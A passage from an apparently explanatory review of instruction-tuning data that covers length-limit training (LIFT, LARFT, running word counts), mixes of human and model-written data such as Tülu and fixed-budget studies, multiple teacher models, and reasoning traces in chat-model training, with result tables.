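| Llama 3 8B, base | 58.1 | 6.1 | 5.0 | 11.1 | 188 | 158 |
| Llama 3 8B, chat | 7.1 | 3.1 | 25.1 | 25.6 | 308 | 285 |

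Most of the improvement in win rate comes from the rule that answers over the limit lose. Among answers within the limit, the Llama 2 base model won about 13.5% of its comparisons after ordinary DPO and 14.6% after LIFT. These aren't the same set of answers in both cases, but the figures suggest that LIFT improved the model's adherence to the limit much more than the quality of its writing.

Without a limit, two of the four LIFT students wrote slightly more than their DPO counterparts and two wrote less, so LIFT doesn't simply make every answer shorter. Yuan and colleagues also tried a version of DPO that penalises length, which reduced the Llama 2 base model's answers on the test with length limits from 216 to 178 words, but 45.0% of them were still too long. When they cut the limits to a tenth, models trained with ordinary DPO exceeded almost all of them, while those trained with LIFT exceeded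 fewer than 10%.

The skill also carried over to length limits worded differently. On IFEval's maximum-word instructions, the Llama 3 base model exceeded the limit 63.6% of the time when trained with DPO and 16.7% when trained with LIFT.

A model can obey a length limit that is too tight for a good answer. In *LIFEBench* (2025), a test of length instructions, the most common pattern was poor quality under very short limits and the best quality at around 512 or 1,024 words. At longer lengths, quality usually fell by less than a point.

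### Telling the model how much it has written

Models miss length targets partly because they are bad at counting their own words. In *Can LLMs Track Their Output Length?*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked three models to estimate the length of their own summaries, and the errors grew with the length of the text.

The researchers have software do the counting. After each sentence, it pauses the model, inserts the number of words, tokens or sentences so far, and resumes generation. The prompt includes an explanation of what the numbers mean.

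Xiao and colleagues first tried this without training, then with SFT on 10,240 questions from ELI5, a collection of questions that need long answers. To make the training data, they asked the model to answer each question at a randomly chosen length. Because the model often missed the target, they replaced the target in the prompt with the answer's actual length, to within a few words. One version of the data also included the running count after every sentence.

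The table shows results for targets of 100 to 400 words. DeepSeek-V3 scored quality by correctness and helpfulness.

| Model and method | Average error (words) | Within 10 words (%) | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, prompt only | 46.1 | 14.7 | 8.06 |
| Qwen3-8B, running count | 20.9 | 56.3 | 7.50 |
| Qwen3-8B, SFT | 27.7 | 24.9 | 8.08 |
| Qwen3-8B, SFT and running count | 14.1 | 53.9 | 8.07 |
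| Llama 3.1 8B, prompt only | 39.6 | 9.8 | 7.45 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, running count | 15.6 | 44.5 | 7.33 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, SFT | 29.2 | 19.1 | 7.46 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, SFT and running count | 15.4 | 52.5 | 7.40 |

The running count brought answers much closer to the target length, but without training it lowered their quality. The largest drop in quality was for Qwen3-8B with a target in tokens, where the score fell from 7.83 to 6.78 and the average error did not improve. According to the researchers, models sometimes put meeting the target ahead of giving a good answer. SFT removed almost all of this loss for word targets.

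SFT was less successful with sentence targets. Llama wrote exactly the right number of sentences 95.8% of the time with the running count alone, but only 44.4% after SFT. Pausing after every sentence can slow a service that generates many answers at once.

### The limits of teaching length by example

SFT on examples with stated lengths doesn't reliably teach a model to follow a length instruction. In LIFT, Yuan and colleagues trained their models with SFT on the preferred responses before applying DPO. After SFT, the Llama 2 chat model broke 50.5% of the length limits, up from 28.2% before it. DPO then reduced the rate to 2.7%.

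Zhang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *LARFT*, found a similar problem when they trained models on 8,732 examples whose stated lengths ranged from 10 to 4,000 words. SFT made all four models worse on two of three length tests. Qwen2.5-7B's score on *LIFEBench* fell from 53.8 to 30.1, and its average error on a test of short limits nearly doubled, from 24.0 to 47.8. Scores improved only on the test of long-form writing.

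Reinforcement learning on the same prompts improved all three. For a response of length $L$ and a target of $c$ words, the reward was

$$R = \max\left(0,\ 1 - \frac{|L - c|}{c}\right)$$

A 150-word answer to a request for 200 words receives a reward of 0.75. Qwen2.5-7B's *LIFEBench* score rose to 70.9 with this reward, and to 80.6 when the model was also trained to count the words in its own outputs.

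Zhang and colleagues suggest two reasons why SFT failed. Long responses dominate the loss, so examples with short length limits carry little weight. SFT also shows the model only responses of the right length, whereas preference training and reinforcement learning also expose it to ones that are too long.

SFT did help Xiao and colleagues' models meet word targets. Those models trained on their own writing, with a much narrower range of lengths, whereas Zhang and colleagues used text from DeepSeek-R1. Either difference could have affected the results, and neither study tested the two separately.

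Nishida and Ishiguro's image descriptions show how narrowly a model can learn to follow length instructions. A 125-billion-parameter teacher model was asked to write single sentences of either 10–14 or 20–24 words that also met vocabulary and syntax requirements. Three student models trained on 1,752 descriptions that met all the rules. The researchers later asked the students for 15–20 or 30–40 words and allowed several sentences. The table shows how often each student's descriptions had the requested length.

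| Student | Trained ranges, before SFT (%) | Trained ranges, after SFT (%) | New ranges, before SFT (%) | New ranges, after SFT (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters | 87.2 | 96.8 | 67.1 | 81.4 |
| 8 billion | 76.6 | 97.6 | 56.5 | 66.3 |
| 32 billion | 53.1 | 97.8 | 6.9 | 20.9 |

The largest student did best on the ranges it had trained on and worst on the new ones, where 628 of its 800 descriptions were too long. The teacher also exceeded the new ranges in 580 of 800 cases, so this isn't only a weakness of small models.

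The table somewhat exaggerates the contrast, because the figures for the trained ranges allow an error of two words, while those for the new ranges allow none. The second test also changed the wording of the instructions and the number of sentences, and any of these changes could have lowered the scores.

A stopping rule helped the largest student more than SFT did. The software ended each description at the first sentence break where it had enough words and sentences. This raised the share of the student's descriptions that met the length, vocabulary and syntax requirements from 11.5% to 34.6% with SFT, and from 4.8% to 35.0% without SFT. With the rule, SFT no longer helped the largest student, but the 4-billion-parameter student still scored 12.9 points higher with SFT than without it.

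In an automated check of the largest student after SFT and DPO, stopping early reduced coverage of the important facts in the image by 4.8 percentage points and raised the accuracy of the remaining claims by 1.4 points.

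## Mixing human and model-written data

Developers can train on both human-written and model-written responses, usually to combine the variety of human writing with the detail and problem-solving of a strong model. Whether this works depends on which datasets they combine and in what proportions.

### What a mixing ratio measures

A "50/50 mix" usually has equal numbers of human and model examples, but if the model's responses are longer, they supply most of the tokens. This would happen, for example, if a developer took the 13,500 Dolly prompts from Schaffelder and Gatt's comparison and used the employee's response for half of them and a longer model response for the other half.

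| Writer | Examples | Mean tokens | Total tokens | Share of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Databricks employees | 6,750 | 78.5 | about 530,000 | 24% |
| Models | 6,750 | 243.2 | about 1,642,000 | 76% |

For an equal split by tokens, the developer would need 3.1 human examples for every model example.

*TrajLong* (2026), which describes training data for models that carry out long tasks with software tools, gives the general formula. If source $i$ has sampling weight $w_i$ and mean length $\bar{L}_i$, its expected share of the tokens is

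$$\frac{w_i \bar{L}_i}{\sum_j w_j \bar{L}_j}$$

One type of data's share of the examples in a mix can differ greatly from its share of the tokens. According to the *Hermes 4 Technical Report* (2025), that model's training data has 3.5 million examples with reasoning traces and 1.6 million without, and those with traces are on average five times as long. Reasoning examples therefore make up 69% of the examples but about 92% of the tokens.

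The best unit depends on how the developer averages the training loss. In the Dolly mix, the employees' responses have 24% of the weight if the developer averages the loss over all tokens, and 50% if the developer averages it within each response first.

The proportions of a data mix should count only tokens that contribute to the loss. In *Beyond Data Schedule* (2026), a study of pretraining, a nominal 1:1 mix of mathematics and other text was only 43.6% mathematics after masking. *K2-V2* (2025), which describes an open reasoning model, avoids this problem by defining its SFT proportions in loss tokens.

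Token shares don't reflect everything a student model learns, though. Each response has one end marker regardless of its length, so half the examples of stopping in the Dolly mix come from the employees. It is therefore best to report both example and loss-token counts.

### The Tülu mixtures

Wang and colleagues trained LLaMA on each of twelve datasets separately and on two mixtures. The human mixture combined Flan V2, CoT, Dolly and OpenAssistant. The larger mixture, used for their Tülu models, added GPT4-Alpaca, Code-Alpaca and ShareGPT. They concatenated the datasets and left other mixing ratios to later work.

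The larger mixture is close to 50/50 by count, with about 250,000 examples from the human datasets and 241,000 from the other three. But the human datasets supply only about a tenth of the response tokens, because ShareGPT conversations average 3.2 replies of about 358 tokens each.

The table shows the results for the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA. Apart from the AlpacaEval win rate, the scores come from tests with answer keys.

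| Training data | AlpacaEval | GSM (school maths) | TydiQA (multilingual) | Programming | BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning) | MMLU (knowledge) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant | 58.1 | 15.0 | 33.4 | 31.9 | 39.6 | 43.3 | 36.9 |
| ShareGPT | 70.5 | 27.0 | 30.5 | 34.1 | 40.4 | 49.3 | 42.0 |
| Human mixture | 35.0 | 38.5 | 47.0 | 25.0 | 39.6 | 50.2 | 39.2 |
| Human and GPT mixture | 56.5 | 40.5 | 45.6 | 35.9 | 43.3 | 49.3 | 45.2 |

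The model trained on the larger mixture had the best average of all the models compared. GPT-4's preferences can't fully explain this, because it also averaged 42.9 on the five tests with answer keys, compared with 39.5 for the best single dataset (CoT) and 40.1 for the human mixture. Still, AlpacaEval accounts for 3.6 points of the 6.0-point gap between the two mixtures' overall averages, and programming accounts for another 1.8.

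Adding the other six datasets in the larger mixture to ShareGPT raised the student's maths score by 13.5 points and its multilingual score by 15.1, but lowered its AlpacaEval win rate by 14.0. With human data, the win rate was also lower for the mixture (35.0%) than for OpenAssistant alone (58.1%).

The likely cause of the drop is Flan V2 and CoT, whose short academic answers help on the maths and multilingual tests but not with open-ended requests. They make up 41% of the larger mixture's examples but only about 4% of its response tokens. If they did cause most of the drop, data with such a small share of the tokens can noticeably change how an assistant answers.

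Which student model is better depends on its intended use. A developer building a conversational assistant might accept weaker maths in return for fuller answers, while someone who needs short answers extracted from documents should prefer the student trained on the mixture.

Broader data helped the largest model less. At 65 billion parameters, the student trained on the larger mixture averaged 56.7 and the ShareGPT student averaged 56.3. The two mixtures scored almost the same on the five tests with answer keys (55.7 and 55.6), so at this size the GPT data mainly improved the AlpacaEval score, from 43.4% to 61.8%. Human raters also saw a large benefit from adding model-written data, which suggests that the improvement wasn't only due to GPT-4's preferences as a judge.

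Adding the GPT data also reduced how often the 13-billion-parameter student wrote toxic text about social groups, from 76.9% to 0.1% in a test designed to provoke such text. Wang and colleagues suspect that students of GPT models learn to refuse almost all requests of this kind.

*Olmo 3* reports similar trade-offs in planning its own mix. The team started with 100,000 examples, added one type of data at a time, and trained the earlier OLMo 2 model on each version.

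| Added data | AlpacaEval | IFEval (following instructions) | School maths | BIG-Bench Hard | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.8 | 61.7 | 30.1 | 29.5 | 23.2 |
| WildChat | 19.2 | 59.7 | 32.2 | 30.7 | 23.2 |
| Flan | 5.8 | 60.3 | 34.7 | 35.0 | 21.3 |
| Instruction following | 5.5 | 74.1 | 42.2 | 24.7 | 14.6 |
| Maths | 5.4 | 54.0 | 39.7 | 23.9 | 18.3 |

WildChat's conversations with ChatGPT more than tripled the AlpacaEval score and changed the other scores by about two points or less. Flan improved the reasoning and maths scores but not the AlpacaEval score. The instruction-following data greatly improved the instruction-following and maths scores but considerably lowered the programming score.

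### Mixing under a fixed budget

Wang and colleagues used public datasets, so adding one didn't mean giving up another. A developer who has to pay for data must give up some of one kind to get more of the other, and Banerjee and colleagues tested mixtures under that condition. If a developer spends a fraction $\alpha$ of the budget on human data, the ratio of human to synthetic examples is

$$\frac{n_{\text{human}}}{n_{\text{synthetic}}} = \frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha} \cdot \frac{c_{\text{synthetic}}}{c_{\text{human}}}$$

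where $c$ is the cost of one example. For conversation, a human example costs about 130 times as much as a synthetic one, so even a budget that strongly favours people buys mostly synthetic data. The table shows what $13,000 would buy at $1.30 per human example and one cent per synthetic example.

| Share of budget for human data | Human examples | Synthetic examples | Synthetic per human example |
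|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9,000 | 130,000 | 14.4 |
| 95% | 9,500 | 65,000 | 6.8 |
| 99% | 9,900 | 13,000 | 1.3 |

To get equal numbers, the developer would have to spend 99.2% of the money on human data.

Banerjee and colleagues trained student models on mixtures of human and synthetic data, spending 95% to 99% of a $13,000 budget on the human data. In nearly every case, the average win rate was lower than with the better of the two sources alone, and in several cases it was lower than with either. Llama's summaries, for example, won 52% to 56% of comparisons after training on mixtures, compared with 59% for human data alone and 72% for the best purely synthetic data. Qwen came closest to an exception in conversation, where one of its two training runs slightly beat the best human-data result at some splits, but the average of the two runs did not.

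In the summarisation mixtures, the synthetic part cost between $130 and $650. Most of the improvement from purely synthetic summaries came within the first $100, so adding more than $12,000 of human data apparently made the student worse. The researchers suggest that mixing dilutes whichever source would have worked better alone. Synthetic summaries cost about two cents each, so the 99% split contained more human examples than synthetic ones, and synthetic examples outnumbering human ones can't fully explain the result.

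Banerjee and colleagues compared each mixture with the best synthetic result at any budget. This somewhat favours the pure sources, because the best of several runs tends to be slightly too high, but it can't explain a gap as large as Llama's.

Mixing also affected response length unexpectedly. In conversation, students trained on mixtures averaged 208 tokens, between the averages for synthetic data (82) and HelpSteer3 (288). In summarisation they averaged only 37, well below students trained on either synthetic data (92) or human data (213) alone.

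These results are compatible with the Tülu results because the two teams tested different things. Wang and colleagues added model-written data to the whole human mixture, and the datasets covered different skills. Banerjee and colleagues split a fixed budget between two sources of data for the same task, so the second source covered few new skills. Their human data also consisted of preference pairs, many with model-written responses.

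In both studies, the mixture usually lost to the better pure source when a language model picked the winner. The Tülu mixture came out ahead only on an average that included maths, programming and other tests, which Banerjee and colleagues didn't measure. Their study also doesn't rule out a benefit from adding a small amount of human data aimed at a specific weakness, which they suggest as future work.

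### Several teachers instead of one

Using several teacher models is a cheaper way to add variety than hiring people. Schaffelder and Gatt tested this approach on their Dolly data by training Llama 3.1 8B and 70B on either responses from one Llama model, equal shares of responses from four models, or the employees' responses.

The table shows results for teachers in the same size bracket as the student. Variety is the lexical diversity score within a single response. Perplexity is the student's average perplexity on the employees' held-out responses, and a lower value means the responses are more familiar to the student.

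| Student and measure | Untuned | One teacher | Four teachers | Human data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B: variety | 75.1 | 73.1 | 75.5 | 76.6 |
| 8B: perplexity | 8.33 | 11.04 | 6.88 | 4.34 |
| 8B: self-preference | 0.258 | 0.193 | 0.159 | −0.013 |
| 70B: variety | 78.1 | 75.8 | 77.4 | 80.6 |
| 70B: perplexity | 5.94 | 5.86 | 4.42 | 3.68 |
| 70B: self-preference | 0.238 | 0.179 | 0.126 | 0.060 |

Training on one teacher reduced variety in both students, and using four teachers recovered most or all of the loss. However, the effect is small and less consistent across responses. Measured by overlap between different answers, the 8B student's output was slightly less varied with four teachers than with one. The students' answers didn't clearly differ in how varied their meanings were.

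The difference in perplexity is larger. The 8B student's perplexity on human text was higher after learning from one teacher, but lower after learning from four. Human data worked best, as expected, since the same employees wrote the training and test responses.

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favour its own writing. To measure it, the researchers had each student compare summaries of 100 news articles and showed it every pair in both orders. The score is the student's average preference for summaries by its original Llama model minus its average preference for other models' summaries, so zero means no bias. Every set of training data reduced the bias, and data from four teachers reduced it slightly more than data from one.

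After training on human data, the 8B student chose the summaries from every source, including people, between 49% and 51% of the time. A judge guessing at random would do the same, so the student's apparent lack of bias is weak evidence that human data removes it. The result for the 70B student trained on human data is more convincing because that student still had clear preferences. It chose its own model's summaries 64% of the time, down from 80% before training, but chose the human ones only 10% of the time.

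The single teacher was always a Llama model, so these results can't separate the benefit of having several teachers from the benefit of having teachers outside the student's own family. Training on each of the other models alone would help separate the two. Schaffelder and Gatt also acknowledge that the four teachers differ in style and safety training, so the number of teachers isn't the only thing that varies.

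More variety may make training less effective, since Li and colleagues found that students often learn better from responses in a consistent style. Schaffelder and Gatt didn't test helpfulness on ordinary requests, but they had a Llama model rate the quality of answers to harmful ones. The 8B student scored 4.92 out of 5 with one teacher and 4.93 with four, so mixing teachers didn't visibly lower quality there. The human data, written by employees, also added variety, but the student trained on it scored only 2.79 and gave seriously harmful answers to 47% of the requests, compared with 4% for one teacher and 2% for four.

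### Adding reasoning traces to a chat model's data

Many current mixes combine ordinary answers with long reasoning traces, which can change how an assistant writes even when the question is simple. *Ministral 3* (Liu, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2026) describes how Mistral tried to improve its small chat models by adding varying proportions of long traces to the SFT data, together with system prompts written for the purpose.

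A larger share of traces raised scores on science and mathematics tests. It also made the models reflect too much, talk to themselves and go back over their work, which the developers considered unnatural in a general chat model. In the published example, the model repeatedly interrupts itself with "Wait" while solving a problem about number bases. The developers don't give scores for the different proportions, so readers can't tell how many traces would be too many.

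Mistral deliberately used long traces to train its separate reasoning models. The developers mixed them with short examples from the general SFT data and put a special system prompt before each trace. Even so, after ordinary SFT, the smallest model, with 3 billion parameters, was wordy and repetitive and sometimes failed to stop generating text. Training it on the token probabilities of a larger reasoning model reduced these problems.

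Training on the two kinds of data in sequence may avoid the unwanted reflection. The *Olmo 3* developers trained their model first on reasoning traces and then on ordinary chat data with the traces removed. The model averaged 47.8 on ten tests, compared with 44.5 when trained on the chat data alone. Its competition maths score rose by 5.6 points, while its AlpacaEval score hardly changed. They report that the answers stayed concise and contained no leftover reasoning. Olmo and Ministral differ in many other ways, so only a direct comparison could show that the order of training made the difference.

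### Mixes that developers disclose

Developers of open models now often publish the composition of their SFT data, but in different units:

- *Olmo 3* counts prompts. Of its 2,152,112 prompts, WildChat supplies 14%, Flan 4% and OpenAssistant 0.3%.
- *Tucano 2 Cool* (2026), on a family of Portuguese models, counts tokens. General instruction following makes up 80% of about 874 million tokens, and maths with written-out reasoning 3%.
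- The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) also counts tokens and separates reasoning data from ordinary instruction data. In the main SFT stage, its programming data has 6.79 billion reasoning tokens and only 0.09 billion others.
- *K2-V2* has about 10 million examples and 10 billion loss tokens. Its developers split each conversation into one example per assistant turn, so a conversation with three replies counts three times.

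These breakdowns are by subject, source or type of reasoning, not by who wrote the responses. Even a familiar dataset name does not reliably indicate who wrote them, because a developer may keep the prompts and replace the responses. The human share of a current mix is therefore hard to work out from published figures.

Some developers choose their data proportions by experimenting on small models. The *Ruyi2 Technical Report* (2026) describes training models with 3 and 7 billion parameters on different mixes and fitting curves to estimate the effect of each type of data. This takes much less compute than testing every mix on a large model, but the best mix for a small model may not suit a large one.

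*K2-Horizon* (2026) compared three pretraining data mixes. The mix with the most SFT-style data gave a 1.5-billion-parameter model the best average score on 13 tests, but the paper's projections ranked it last for longer training of models with 3.6 to 31.2 billion parameters.
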